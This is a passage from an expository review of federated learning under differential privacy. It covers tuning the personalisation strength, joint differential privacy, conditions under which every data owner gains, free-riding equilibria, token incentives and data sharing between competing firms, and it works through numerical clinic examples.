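Other ways of adapting models use the data more often, which uses up more of the privacy budget. Liu and colleagues tested Ditto, which trains a personal model alongside the shared one and so passes over the records at least twice as often. It therefore needed more noise for the same ε, and it was less accurate than the simpler pull. IFCA sorts owners into clusters by letting each one pick the model that fits its data best. Each pick reveals something about the records, and picking in every round used too much of the privacy budget to be practical.

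Clustering did help when Liu and colleagues used it only at the start of training. They divided handwritten digits among 40 owners in four groups and rotated each group's images by a different angle. Their method clustered the owners briefly, then pulled each owner's model towards the mean of its cluster. It matched IFCA when the owners in a group were otherwise alike, and it remained the best method when each owner's images also had their own pattern of white patches.

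### What does it cost to choose the pull strength?

Liu and colleagues report accuracies for the best λ, which they found by training with many values and comparing the results. Their stated ε does not account for this search, even though the chosen λ can reveal something about an owner's data. For example, if an owner picks a large λ because it works best, that owner's patients probably resemble the average.

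In the worst case, keeping the best of ten private training runs uses as much of the privacy budget as publishing all ten. Ten runs at ε = 0.5 would then give a guarantee of only ε = 5. A known remedy is to draw the number of runs at random, so that the privacy loss increases only by a constant factor or with the logarithm of the expected number of runs. However, the random draw often allows only one or two runs, and the added privacy loss is still considerable. Liu and colleagues calculated the effect of trying an average of ten values of λ in their averaging model. In some settings, the extra noise left even the best λ with a larger error than untuned local training or federated averaging.

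The clinics could instead calculate λ* from its formula. They know a² and can estimate s²/n, but h² is hard to measure in a small group. They can estimate it by taking the variance of the ten noisy averages, which uses no additional privacy budget, and subtracting s²/n + a². At ε = 0.5 with h² = 2, this estimate has a standard error of 2.8, which is larger than h².

λ doesn't need to be exact. For these ten clinics, error is lowest at λ = 2, where it is 1.60, and rises only to 1.76 at λ = 1 and 1.70 at λ = 4. Any λ above about 0.5 beats both training alone and the shared average. The clinics could agree on a rough value before looking at their data, perhaps from public statistics on regional differences, and use none of their privacy budget on tuning. Trained models may be more sensitive to λ, because a strong pull can also disrupt the training steps.

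### When the owner keeps its model to itself

Many owners never release their models, so it is enough to protect each owner's records from the other owners. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses joint differential privacy, which is designed for this case. Under this guarantee, changing one of owner j's records can change what all the other owners receive only slightly, but it can change owner j's own model by any amount. Training alone satisfies the guarantee with ε = 0.

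The clinics that mix their own clean average with noisy messages from others, and keep the result to themselves, already meet this guarantee.

For trained models, Huang and colleagues split the parameters into a shared part, which needs noise, and a personal part, which doesn't. With N owners and n records each, and if most of what the model has to learn is in the shared part, their error bounds are proportional to

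1/√n for training alone and

1/√(nN) + √(ℓ · ln(1/δ)) / (εnN) for joining,

where ℓ is the number of shared parameters. The second bound is smaller when

N − √N > √(ℓ · ln(1/δ)/n) / ε.

As with averages, joining becomes better with more owners, fewer shared parameters or a larger ε. The bounds omit constants, so they don't give a reliable break-even number.

Huang and colleagues divided 10,000 images among 4 to 512 owners, gave each owner images from at most eight of the ten classes, and tested each model on images with the same mix of classes. The table shows accuracy at record-level ε = 1 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (items of clothing).

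| Owners | Images each | MNIST, alone | MNIST, joint | FashionMNIST, alone | FashionMNIST, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 94.5% | 46.6% | 88.9% | 45.3% |
| 16 | 625 | 94.6% | 32.1% | 85.8% | 42.1% |
| 64 | 156 | 92.1% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| 128 | 78 | 86.4% | 81.7% | 75.1% | 67.2% |
| 256 | 39 | 76.8% | 78.4% | 64.9% | 69.1% |
| 512 | 20 | 72.4% | 74.2% | 63.6% | 66.7% |

On both datasets, joint training was less accurate than training alone with up to 128 owners and more accurate with 256 and 512. The gains were between 1.6 and 4.2 points, and the MNIST result for 512 owners varied by 8 points between runs. Without noise, joint training reached 93% on MNIST with 512 owners, so the noise added for privacy removed most of the potential gain.

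The total stayed at 10,000 images, so adding owners left each with fewer, and joint training began to beat local training mainly because local training got worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a group needs more than 128 members. The accuracy of joint training on MNIST fell when the number of owners rose from 128 to 256. The experiment also doesn't cover cases like a group of hospitals recruiting new members, where the group keeps the data it already has. The bounds don't explain why joint accuracy was below 50% with 4 or 16 owners, since the total amount of data was the same. Huang and colleagues changed the training schedule with the number of owners, which may be part of the reason.

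Keeping part of the model personal usually helped. On MNIST with 512 owners, it gave 74.2% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for joint training with noise on every parameter. But the benefit depends on which part is personal. In another test on MNIST, keeping a layer near the output personal raised accuracy from 74.0% to 78.4%. Keeping both early layers personal instead lowered it to 18.6%, because the shared layers received very different inputs from each owner.

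More recent work builds on the same split. *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) extends it to models that generate images, and relies on the noise that these models already add to their training images. Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, analyse linear regression in which the owners' models differ but have a common structure. Each owner's d coefficients equal a shared table multiplied by k personal numbers, with k much smaller than d. The owners learn the table together under owner-level protection, then each fits its k numbers privately at home, without noise. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error is

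d²k/(N²ε²) + d/(nN) + k/n.

The first term is the error added by privacy, which is smaller by a factor of about dk than in an earlier algorithm from 2021 and falls with the square of the number of owners. The last term is the error that remains once the table is accurate, and it replaces the d/n of ordinary local regression. With d = 50, k = 2 and ε = 1, under the formula, joint training breaks even at roughly 100 owners if each has 100 records, and at about 320 if each has 1,000. Owners with more records need a larger group because their own models are better, while the noise for owner-level protection doesn't shrink as their datasets grow. The proof requires features that are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is rarely true of real patient data.

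Snedeker and colleagues also prove that a newcomer can take the published table, fit its own k numbers and get the same kind of accuracy as the members. The newcomer sends nothing, so its records stay completely private. Once the members have published a good table, a hospital that stayed out can therefore do as well as one that joined.

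## Can the terms be set so that every owner gains?

The amount of noise the owners add is the main factor in how much accuracy each one gains by joining and how much privacy it gives up. A mutually beneficial protocol sets the noise so that every owner does at least as well as it would by training alone, counting both accuracy and privacy. Tsoy and colleagues worked out when such a protocol exists.

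### Putting accuracy and privacy on one scale

Their model gives each owner the utility

−leak² − λ·err².

Here leak is the owner's record-level ε, and err² is the mean squared error of its final estimate. The owner's loss is the same quantity without the minus signs. Local training leaks nothing, so its loss is λ times the err² of the owner's local estimate. An owner joins if the terms offered don't raise its loss above that level.

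The number λ is how much squared privacy budget the owner would give up to reduce its squared error by one unit. A clinic with 100 patients has a local error of 1 in the averaging example, so with λ = 0.1 its loss from training alone is 0.1. Even a perfect estimate would reduce that loss by only 0.1, so the clinic would never accept an ε above √0.1, or about 0.32.

Because the privacy penalty grows with the square of ε, it rises three times as much when ε goes from 0.1 to 0.2 as when ε goes from 0 to 0.1, and it is almost zero for a very small leak. The utility leaves out δ and the expense of running the system. Tsoy and colleagues assume that every owner knows its own λ.

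### When do acceptable terms exist?

Suppose each owner adds its own noise, with variance a², and combines the others' messages with its own clean average. Its error is then 1/(ρ + γ), where ρ is the precision of its clean average and γ the total precision of the messages it receives. Its privacy loss is κ/a, where κ = √(2 ln(1.25n²)) · B/n comes from the usual formula for Gaussian noise. The owner gains if

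κ²/a² < λ · (1/ρ − 1/(ρ + γ)).

Let β be the precision of the owner's own message. Writing a² in terms of β and rearranging gives

β/(β + γ) < ζ · ρ/(ρ + γ), where ζ = λ/(λ + κ²ρ²).

The left-hand side is the owner's share of the total transmitted precision. The right-hand side is always below ζ and comes close to it only when γ is small, so ζ is an upper limit on the share the owner is willing to supply. The shares add up to 1, so every owner can gain only if their values of ζ add up to more than 1. This condition is also sufficient, because if each owner supplies a share in proportion to its ζ and all of them add a lot of noise, γ becomes small enough for every owner to satisfy its inequality.

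For identical owners the condition becomes N > 1 + κ²ρ²/λ. In the example with 100 records per clinic, κ²ρ² is about 0.755.

| λ | Largest ε a perfect estimate is worth | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 77 |

The 77 equals the earlier break-even number for the plain mean at ε = 0.1, because the two conditions are the same when λ = ε² and the local error is 1.

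Dataset size hardly matters here. κ²ρ² equals 2 ln(1.25n²) · B²/s⁴, which depends on n only through a logarithm because large owners' lower noise and smaller gain in accuracy largely cancel out. If each owner has 10,000 records and λ = 0.1, the smallest group is 16 instead of 9.

Adding an owner with a different value of λ can make an agreement possible. Five clinics with λ = 0.1 will each supply at most 11.7% of the precision. Their limits add up to 58.5%, short of the required 100%, so no terms suit all five. A sixth clinic with λ = 1 has a limit of 57%, which brings the total to 115%. Under one workable set of terms, the five cautious clinics use ε = 0.077 and the sixth uses ε = 0.173. The five then reduce their error by 6.5% and the sixth by 3.8%. The sixth gains less accuracy because it supplies almost half of the precision and benefits only from what the others send. After subtracting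 the privacy loss, the cautious clinics are better off by 0.5% of their original loss and the sixth by 0.8%.

### How much noise is best for the group?

If all owners have the same λ and use the same noise, joining reduces each owner's loss by

λ(N − 1) / (ρ(N + ρa²)) − κ²/a².

The first term is the value of the extra accuracy and the second is the privacy loss. Adding noise lowers both. Their difference is largest at

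a² = Nκ / (√((N − 1)λ) − κρ),

where it equals (√((N − 1)λ) − κρ)² / (Nρ). The table shows this optimum for clinics with 100 records and λ = 0.1.

| Owners | Best ε | Error (local training = 1) | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.07% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 13% |
| 33 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 83% |

Nine clinics can set terms that benefit all of them, but the benefit is less than a thousandth of their loss, and legal fees would exceed it. With twenty clinics, the error falls by 35%, but the privacy loss cancels nearly two thirds of that benefit. The best ε rises until the group has about 33 members. It then falls because a large group gets enough accuracy even from very noisy messages. Twenty owners with 10,000 records each would reduce their loss by only 1.2%.

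Tsoy and colleagues assume that the owners add the noise. If a trusted coordinator adds it once instead, or secure aggregation has the same effect, the condition for identical owners becomes (N − 1)² > κ²ρ²/λ. The smallest group sizes in the first table go from 2, 9 and 77 to 2, 4 and 10. The five cautious clinics no longer need a sixth, and they can remove 8% of their loss. Twenty such clinics can remove 70% instead of 13%, at an ε of 0.11 instead of 0.15. No adjustment of owner-added noise gains nearly as much, so a group that can't find acceptable terms should consider secure aggregation before it seeks more members.

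### What changes for trained models?

In the analysis of training, every owner uses the shared model instead of combining the messages with its own clean data. An owner can therefore gain only if the combined precision of the messages exceeds that of its own clean data.

If the clinics with λ = 0.1 have to use the shared average, the smallest group rises from 9 to 33. At that size, the shared average has about half the error of a local one, and the privacy loss cancels the whole benefit.

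The analysis of training covers convex models whose error curves upwards in every direction. Each owner splits its records into random batches and uses each batch once. In every round it sends the average gradient of one batch plus noise, and the coordinator weights the messages by their precision. The trade-off between accuracy and privacy comes down to one number per owner,

ψ = λ / (c·d·κ²ρ²),

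where d is the number of parameters, c is the product of the largest and smallest curvature, and ρ is now the precision of one batch's gradient. Terms that benefit everyone exist if and only if some positive x satisfies

Σ ψ_i x / ((ψ_i + 1)x + 1) ≥ x + 1.

The variable x measures how far the combined precision exceeds that of one owner's clean gradient. For every owner to gain, it is sufficient that the sum of ψ_i/(ψ_i + 2) over all owners is at least 2, and necessary that the sum of ψ_i/√(ψ_i + 1) is at least 4. For identical owners, the exact condition is (N − 1)²/N ≥ 4/ψ, or roughly N ≥ 2 + 4/ψ. When ψ is small, the required number of owners therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

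These formulas are much too pessimistic to use as they stand. Estimating an average is a training problem with one parameter, so the formulas can be checked against the direct calculation for a shared average. For the clinics with λ = 0.1, the direct calculation gave 33 owners, while the training formulas require about 13,000 if the search for the average covers a range of 20. Most of the difference comes from the bound on the privacy loss, whose square contains a factor of 256 and an extra logarithm.

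### Do enough participants always make it work?

Tsoy and colleagues also prove a general result that doesn't depend on the squared utility. It assumes that owners prefer less error and less leakage, that their preferences come from a finite set of types, and that none of them can learn a perfect model alone. At a fixed noise level, the error must also fall to zero as the group grows. The proof then takes three steps:

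1. Pick a leak so small that every type of owner would accept it in return for a perfect model.
2. Pick a noise level that keeps each owner's leak below this limit.
3. Add owners until the model is close enough to perfect.

If there is a finite set of owner types, the same noise level for everyone benefits every owner once enough of them participate. Without that limit, the group could attract increasingly cautious members, whose demands rise as fast as the accuracy does.

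The third step works only if the newcomers don't increase the leak fixed in the second step. That holds for differential privacy, which limits what an owner's own message can reveal, however many others take part. It fails for another privacy measure in the same paper, which defines leak² as the amount by which the messages improve an observer's best guess of an owner's records. Before seeing any messages, the observer knows only that the true average comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/τ.

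In a large group, the other owners' messages reveal the true average almost exactly. This improves the guess about every owner's records by 1/τ, even if the owner drowns its own message in noise. The most that better accuracy can be worth is λ/(ρ + τ), so a large group can benefit everyone only if

λ > (ρ + τ)/τ.

With ρ = τ = 1, every owner can gain only if λ exceeds 2. Below that, even a million participants are not enough. If λ is between 2 and 4, slightly informative messages make everyone worse off, and a group gains only if it shares a lot of information. Tsoy and colleagues write that mutually beneficial protocols existed for large N in all the cases they analysed, but their limit theorem for this measure contradicts that when λ is small.

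The two measures count different harms. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, give the example of a study that finds a high risk of cancer in a certain town. The finding can harm every resident, including those who took no part. Since an individual's refusal wouldn't prevent the study, Hsu and colleagues count only the additional harm from taking part. The reconstruction measure counts all the harm, because it compares joining with no collaboration at all. That comparison suits owners deciding whether to set up a federation, but a hospital deciding whether to join one that will go ahead anyway should count only the additional harm.

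Privacy costs can also grow with the group for a more practical reason, which is that each new member is another place where data could leak. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) models this with a privacy cost proportional to N^α · ε, where N is the size of the group. Each participant holds a single record and wants to know the average. When α is positive, every member adds to the risk, and when α = 0, the cost doesn't depend on group size. Secure aggregation corresponds to α = −1.

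If a planner chooses the members and their noise to minimise everyone's combined loss, the best group includes everyone when α is below ½ and the population is large. The squared error then scales as N^((2α−1)/3), so having a thousand times as many participants reduces it to a tenth when α = 0 and to a thousandth when α = −1. When α is above ½, either the best group stays small however many people are available, or no group is worthwhile.

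### The same noise for everyone?

The six clinics in the earlier example can agree only because they use different noise levels. A uniform level has to suit the most cautious members, and clinics with λ = 0.1 need a group of nine before any uniform level benefits them. Setting each owner's noise according to its preferences avoids this problem. For averages, if any terms benefit every owner, then so do some terms that make each message's precision proportional to the sender's ζ.

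Tsoy and colleagues compared personalised noise with uniform noise in a simulation with five owners of 100 records each. They drew each owner's λ at random, searched for the terms that gave the most total precision without making any owner worse off, and repeated this 1,000 times for each typical value of λ. Personalised noise always did better, and its advantage was largest when the owners cared most about privacy. Under the reconstruction measure, however, it did better for small λ but worse for large λ, where the underlying formula is less accurate.

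Large groups lose less from a uniform privacy level. Bassily and colleagues prove that if everyone's aversion to privacy loss lies within fixed limits, a planner can choose one ε, let each person join or stay out, and keep both the combined loss and the squared error within a constant factor of the planner's best result. This holds for every α they consider, but the constant factor can still be large for a group of six.

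One of their examples shows how the freedom to stay out affects the choice of ε. Five people each have a squared error of 1 alone. Four have a privacy cost of 0.1ε and the fifth has one of 0.4ε. An ε of 1.71 minimises their combined loss but gives the fifth person a loss of 1.02, which is higher than the 1 from staying out. Lowering ε to 1.6 raises the combined loss by only 0.3% and reduces the fifth person's loss to 0.996, so that person joins.

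Personalised terms also help less when a trusted coordinator adds the noise once, because the same noise protects everybody. Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade (2023) found in *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands* that the users with the strictest privacy demands largely determine the error of an average in this setting. Less demanding users can get more privacy than they asked for without losing accuracy.

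### How much depends on the utility function?

Squaring ε may make agreement look easier than it is. In an appendix, Tsoy and colleagues replace leak² with leak, so the penalty for a small first leak is no longer negligible. To make the two versions comparable, the table sets λ so that a perfect estimate is worth the same ε in both. The clinics again have 100 records each and weight the messages optimally.

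| Largest ε a perfect estimate is worth | Smallest group, squared ε | Smallest group, linear ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.32 | 9 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 77 | 304 |

The linear version needs roughly four times as many owners when privacy matters a lot. Dataset size also matters again. For a fixed λ, the smallest group in which every owner can gain grows roughly in proportion to the number of records per owner, so a few owners with very large datasets can't find terms that benefit them all.

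Hsu and colleagues give an argument for the linear version. If a person expects privacy-related harm of E without taking part, differential privacy with δ = 0 limits the additional expected harm from taking part to (e^ε − 1)E. In their example, smokers fear that their insurer will find out and raise their premiums by $1,274. If they think there is a 20% chance of this even if they don't take part, E is about $255. Taking part then adds at most $27 at ε = 0.1 and $56 at ε = 0.2, so the limit is nearly proportional to ε in this range. At ε = 1 it is $438. Instead of guessing λ, a hospital could add up these amounts over its patients and compare the total with the value of a better model. Tsoy and colleagues suggest that an organisation's λ might come from profits, for example from the customers it would lose after a leak.

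Other simplifications make agreement look harder than it is. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, four clinics would gain if the noise were calibrated exactly, whereas under the usual formula at least nine would be needed.

### What if the owners' data differ?

Tsoy and colleagues assume that all the data follow the same pattern, but differences between owners don't rule out an agreement on averages. Suppose the clinics' true averages have variance h², and each clinic knows h² and uses it to weight the messages against its own clean average. The condition for identical owners still applies unchanged, but the best noise variance is 1 + ρh² times as large, and the benefit shrinks by the same factor. For twenty clinics with λ = 0.1 whose readmission rates typically lie 5 percentage points from the centre, the reduction in loss falls from 13% to 6.5%. This is an average over possible clinics, so the most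 unusual ones may still be worse off.

Training in smaller groups may work when owners differ too much for one shared model to benefit everyone. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) models owners who choose between joint and local training, and finds that those with similar data quality join as a group.

The coordinator can also change how much weight each owner's update gets. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, let the owners measure their own benefit instead of relying on a theoretical error bound:

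1. The coordinator sends each owner the shared model and the weight its update received.
2. The owner removes its own contribution from the model, then mixes it back in at different weights and tests each version on records it has held out.
3. It fits a curve to the results and reports the curve along with the lowest accuracy at which it would stay.
4. The coordinator looks for weights that meet as many of these demands as possible.

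This method replaces the loose bounds and the assumption of identical data, two of the weakest parts of the earlier approach. But the owners' utility includes only accuracy, not privacy loss. The method also assumes that owners report truthfully, although an owner could exaggerate its demands to get a model that suits it better. No published method yet both measures accuracy on each owner's own data and includes privacy loss in the owner's utility.

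### Can every owner gain at every stage?

Terms that benefit everyone in the end can still leave owners worse off during training. In the experiments of *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, between 79% and 100% of owners had an accumulated loss after 200 rounds when nothing limited their losses. These losses reflect the effort of training but not any loss of privacy.

A safeguard that lets owners reduce their contributions whenever their accumulated loss would exceed an agreed limit can stop the training altogether. In the first rounds, the shared model is worse than every owner's local model, so all the owners reach the limit and cut their contributions to zero. The shared model then never becomes good enough to bring them back. With tight limits, this happened in 56 of 57 runs.

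This is why the paper's guarantee starts only after a grace period. On CIFAR-10 photographs that differed strongly between owners, the guarantee and personalised models together raised the share of owners at or above their local baseline in a typical later round from 14% to 88%.

Even well-chosen terms protect an owner only if the others keep to them. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies owners who pay to collect data and exchange it without adding privacy noise. It presents terms under which every owner gains as long as all follow the agreed strategy, and proves that no worthwhile scheme can guarantee each owner a benefit regardless of what the others do.

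## What happens when each owner chooses its own privacy level?

When each owner combines the others' messages with its own clean average, its error depends on the noise in their messages but not on the noise in its own. An owner that controls its own noise therefore does best by sending pure noise, whatever the group has agreed. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from joint training while contributing little or nothing useful.

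The twenty clinics with 100 records each and λ = 0.1 did best as a group at about ε = 0.15. The table compares one clinic's loss (error and privacy combined) with its loss from training alone.

| The clinic's own choice | The other 19 use ε = 0.15 | The other 19 send pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Use ε = 0.15 | 13% lower | 22% higher |
| Send pure noise | 35% lower | No change |

Sending pure noise is the better choice in both columns. All twenty clinics therefore do so and have only their local estimates, although each would be better off if they all kept the agreement. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. A group can also break up gradually. Once ten of the clinics send pure noise, the other ten would do better alone, even if they know which messages to ignore.

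An owner can remove its own noise even when only the plain average of all messages is published, because it remembers the noise it added. If one of ten clinics adds a random draw of 50 to its message, the published average rises by 5, and that clinic can subtract the 5. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) derives the error that remains after this correction. For similar owners, it is s²/(nN) plus 1/N² times the sum of the other owners' noise variances.

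### A game between two owners

Free-riding is less attractive if an owner has to live with its own noise. Pejó, Tang and Biczók (2019), in *Together or Alone*, analyse two owners that train one model together and both use the result. Each owner n chooses a protection level p_n between 0 (none) and 1 (the maximum). Its utility is

B_n · b(θ_n, Φ_n(p₁, p₂)) − C_n · c(p_n).

Here θ_n is the owner's error from local training, and Φ_n is the joint model's error on the owner's data. Φ_n rises as either owner increases its protection. The benefit b is zero if the joint model is no better than the local one, and otherwise grows with the improvement. The privacy loss c falls from 1 with no protection to 0 at maximum protection. B_n and C_n are the weights the owner gives to accuracy and privacy, and each owner knows the other's weights.

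To measure how much accuracy the owners give up, Pejó and colleagues define the price of privacy at an equilibrium (p₁*, p₂*) as

1 − Σ b(θ_n, Φ_n(p₁*, p₂*)) / Σ b(θ_n, Φ_n(0, 0)),

where both sums run over the two owners. A price of 0 means that they keep the whole benefit of joint training, and a price of 1 means that they lose all of it. The formula leaves out the value of the privacy they gain, so two cautious owners may be content with a high price.

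Not collaborating is always an equilibrium. If one owner chooses maximum protection, the joint model can't beat the other owner's local model. The other owner would then lose privacy by revealing anything and gain nothing in return, so it also chooses the maximum. Two owners can end up in this equilibrium even if both would gain from sharing. Unlike in the averaging game, it need not be the only equilibrium.

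An owner with no privacy concerns (C_n = 0) adds no protection, because protection would only make its model worse. Pejó and colleagues give the example of a company that sells joint training as a service. Its customer then has three options. It can share without protection, stay out, or choose the level at which a little more protection would cost as much in accuracy as it saves in privacy. With linear benefit and loss functions, this level satisfies

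∂Φ/∂p = C/B.

If both owners care about privacy, each one's best choice depends on the other's. Pejó and colleagues derive a condition under which the choices settle down:

∂²b(θ₁, Φ₁)/∂p₁∂p₂ = ∂²b(θ₂, Φ₂)/∂p₁∂p₂.

The game is a potential game if each owner's protection changes the effect of the other's protection by the same amount for both models. This condition holds, for example, if the benefit is linear and the harm from the two owners' noise adds up. In a potential game, a single function rises whenever either owner changes its choice to its own advantage. If the owners take turns improving their choices, the function keeps rising until neither can improve further.

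The paper states that the condition guarantees an equilibrium other than staying apart. But the theorem it relies on guarantees only that a potential game has at least one equilibrium, and staying apart is already one. Whether another exists depends on the owners' data and weights.

### Film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix

Pejó and colleagues looked for such equilibria using about a million film ratings from MovieLens and ten million from Netflix. They divided the users between two imaginary companies that trained a recommendation model together. The model represents each user and each film by four numbers and predicts a rating from them. The companies had no users in common, so they exchanged only the films' numbers. Each tested the model on a fifth of its own ratings.

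Without privacy protection, joint training beat local training on both datasets, however unequal the two companies were. The smaller company gained more, as in the averaging example, and could use stronger protection before the joint model became worse than its local one.

The companies could protect their ratings by withholding some of them or by adding noise to each one. With either method, a company's protection reduced its own accuracy more than its partner's. The next table shows the equilibria when the companies add noise and split the MovieLens data equally. A C/B ratio of about 1 means the privacy loss from unprotected sharing roughly cancels the gain in accuracy.

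| C/B of the two companies | Equilibrium | Price of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Both up to 0.3 | No noise | 0 |
| One up to 0.3, the other 0.4–0.9 | Only the more cautious company adds noise, at ε = 4 | 0.066 |
| Both 0.4–0.9 | Both add noise at ε = 4 | 0.131 |
| Either 1 or more | No collaboration | 1 |

Pejó and colleagues found these equilibria by starting with no protection and letting the companies adjust their choices in turn. When they started with stronger protection, more combinations of weights ended in no collaboration. Two owners that start with strong protection and wait for each other to reduce it may therefore never collaborate.

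When a company could protect its data by withholding ratings and its partner had no privacy concerns, it shared all its ratings if C/B was at most 0.99 and otherwise did not take part. Adding noise instead gave it an intermediate option, ε = 4, when C/B was between 0.35 and 1.15.

The protection is weaker than the stated ε = 4 implies. The noise is scaled to the trained model's sensitivity, 1.197, but the companies add it to ratings that can differ by 4 after preprocessing. The guarantee that follows directly for a single rating is therefore ε ≈ 13, about 3.3 times the stated value. It also covers only one rating, while the average MovieLens user had given 165.

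### Why does using the shared model reduce free-riding?

The effect of having to use the shared model is easy to calculate for the clinics. Suppose each must use the plain average as published, without subtracting its own noise. Noise with variance a² in its message now adds a²/N² to its own squared error, so it chooses the a² that minimises

κ²/a² + λa²/N², which is a² = κN/√λ.

If the clinics chose a common noise level together, they would count the harm to everyone and minimise

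κ²/a² + λa²/N, which gives a² = κ√N/√λ.

When each clinic chooses its own noise level, it therefore adds a finite amount of noise, but the variance of that noise is √N times what would be best for the group. This is because the clinic bears only 1/N of the harm its noise causes. The table shows the result for twenty clinics that value accuracy highly (λ = 1).

| Who sets the noise | ε | Error (local training = 1) | Loss removed | Smallest group that gains |
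|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 0.44 | 0.24 | 56% | 5 |
| Each clinic for itself | 0.21 | 0.92 | 4% | 15 |

So having to use the shared average prevents a complete collapse but leaves almost none of the benefit. Clinics that care more about privacy lose even that small benefit. At λ = 0.1, a group of 33 can gain if it agrees on the noise level, but no group of any size gains if each clinic sets its own. Gaining when each clinic sets its own level requires λ above 0.755.

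It is harder for an owner to undo its own noise when the owners are training a model. Noise from an early round changes the model from which everyone computes later updates, so subtracting it at the end doesn't restore the clean result. In their analysis of training, Dorner and colleagues let owners remove only the noise they added in the last round.

In the film experiment, each company fitted its own users' numbers to its noisy ratings, which probably explains part of the harm it did to itself. After the joint training, it could keep the shared film numbers and refit its users' numbers to the clean ratings without revealing anything more. Any owner that fine-tunes a shared model locally on clean data can undo part of the damage in a similar way, so it has less reason to limit its noise.

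Another run with Netflix data shows that some free-riding remains even when the owners use the shared model. Both companies had a privacy weight of 0.1 and an accuracy weight of 1. In the equilibrium, both added noise at ε = 4, and their utilities were 0.14 and 0.06, compared with 0.21 and 0.07 without noise. The noise reduced their combined accuracy gain from 0.48 to 0.36, a price of privacy of 0.25, and lowered each company's privacy loss by only 0.02.

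With many owners, calculating each one's best response to all the others becomes impractical. *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning* (Zhao and Chen, 2026) simplifies the problem by letting each owner respond only to the population's average choice. It proves that an equilibrium exists when owners pick from a finite list of privacy levels. But an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the owners gain, since the twenty clinics that all send pure noise are in equilibrium too.

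### Can access to the model pay for lower noise?

One remedy is to withhold the shared model from owners that add too much noise. The mechanism in *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* does this with tokens, an artificial currency that has no use outside the training:

1. The coordinator announces an acceptable privacy budget ε_a, and each owner commits to one ε for every round.
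2. In each round, an owner earns tokens for its noisy update. A larger ε earns more.
3. The latest model costs C tokens. An owner that uses ε_a earns C/n per round, exactly enough to buy a model every n rounds.
4. Tokens expire after n rounds, and owners may not compute updates from a model more than n rounds old.

Every owner that takes part chooses exactly ε_a. An owner that chose a smaller ε could never save enough tokens and would drop out after n rounds, having lost privacy for no benefit. Choosing a larger ε would mean giving up extra privacy for tokens the owner doesn't need.

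Owners can still leave. If V(t) is the value of the model after round t and c(ε_a) is the privacy cost of one round, an owner stays only while

V(t + n) − V(t) ≥ n · c(ε_a).

Models improve more slowly as training goes on, so at some point the next improvement may be too small to justify continuing. Short intervals are best for keeping owners in joint training, and the paper sets the interval to n = 1.

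The experiments simulated three or ten owners training on handwritten digits for up to 50 rounds. When ε_a was 25, the owners left early (the paper gives round 10 in one place and round 18 in another). With three owners and ε_a = 17, training lasted until round 42, and at ε_a = 15 everyone stayed to the end. Demanding less noise can leave the group with a worse model because the owners stop contributing before training ends.

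Dividing the owners into groups that take turns made them stay longer. With two groups, each owner contributes every other round but receives two rounds of improvement when it next buys the model, so the condition for staying becomes V(t + 2) − V(t) ≥ c(ε_a). At ε = 20, ten owners who all contributed every round quit at round 28. When split into two groups of five, they all stayed until the end. Each owner also made half as many contributions, which lowers its total privacy loss.

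The rounds in which owners left depend on assumed value and cost curves, and the paper used the same curves for a second dataset of colour photographs. The simulated owners left when one curve fell below the other, so the runs don't show when a real hospital or bank would leave. In the runs with three owners, accuracy also dropped sharply after they left, because each owner kept training on its own few digits and was then tested on all ten. An owner could avoid this by keeping the last shared model. The privacy budgets are also very loose. They apply to each round, and even ε = 15 allows a probability ratio of more than three million.

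### What if the participants are rivals?

So far, we have assumed that an owner doesn't care how good its partner's model becomes. But if the two are competitors, a better model can help the partner take the owner's customers. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) studies companies whose production costs fall as they train on more data, such as two taxi firms that use trip data to schedule drivers. A firm with n records has a cost per unit of a + b/n^β, where a smaller β means a harder learning task. The firms add no privacy noise, so competition is the only obstacle to collaboration.

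If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, sharing all data raises firm 1's profit when

(2 − γ) · (n₁^(−β) − (n₁ + n₂)^(−β)) > γ · (n₂^(−β) − n₁^(−β)).

In this formula, γ measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 for unrelated products to nearly 1 for interchangeable ones. The left-hand side reflects the firm's own savings, and the right-hand side reflects the cost advantage it loses over its rival. The smaller firm has no such advantage to lose, so it always gains, while the larger firm gains only if its rival brings enough data.

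With β = 1 and similar products (γ = 0.8), the rival must hold at least 39% of the combined records. If the products are less alike (γ = 0.2), 24% is enough. If the firms compete on price instead, which usually makes competition fiercer, the threshold for similar products rises to 43%. A harder task lowers the threshold slightly, because extra data then stay useful for longer.

Firms can also negotiate over how much to share. Tsoy and Konstantinov find that the smaller firm then shares all its data, while the larger one shares only part. For β = 1 and γ = 0.8, a firm with 100,000 records would share only about 130 of them with a rival that has 10,000 and shares them all. A small owner may thus get almost nothing from a large direct competitor, even if it could gain a lot from a non-competitor, such as a hospital in another region.

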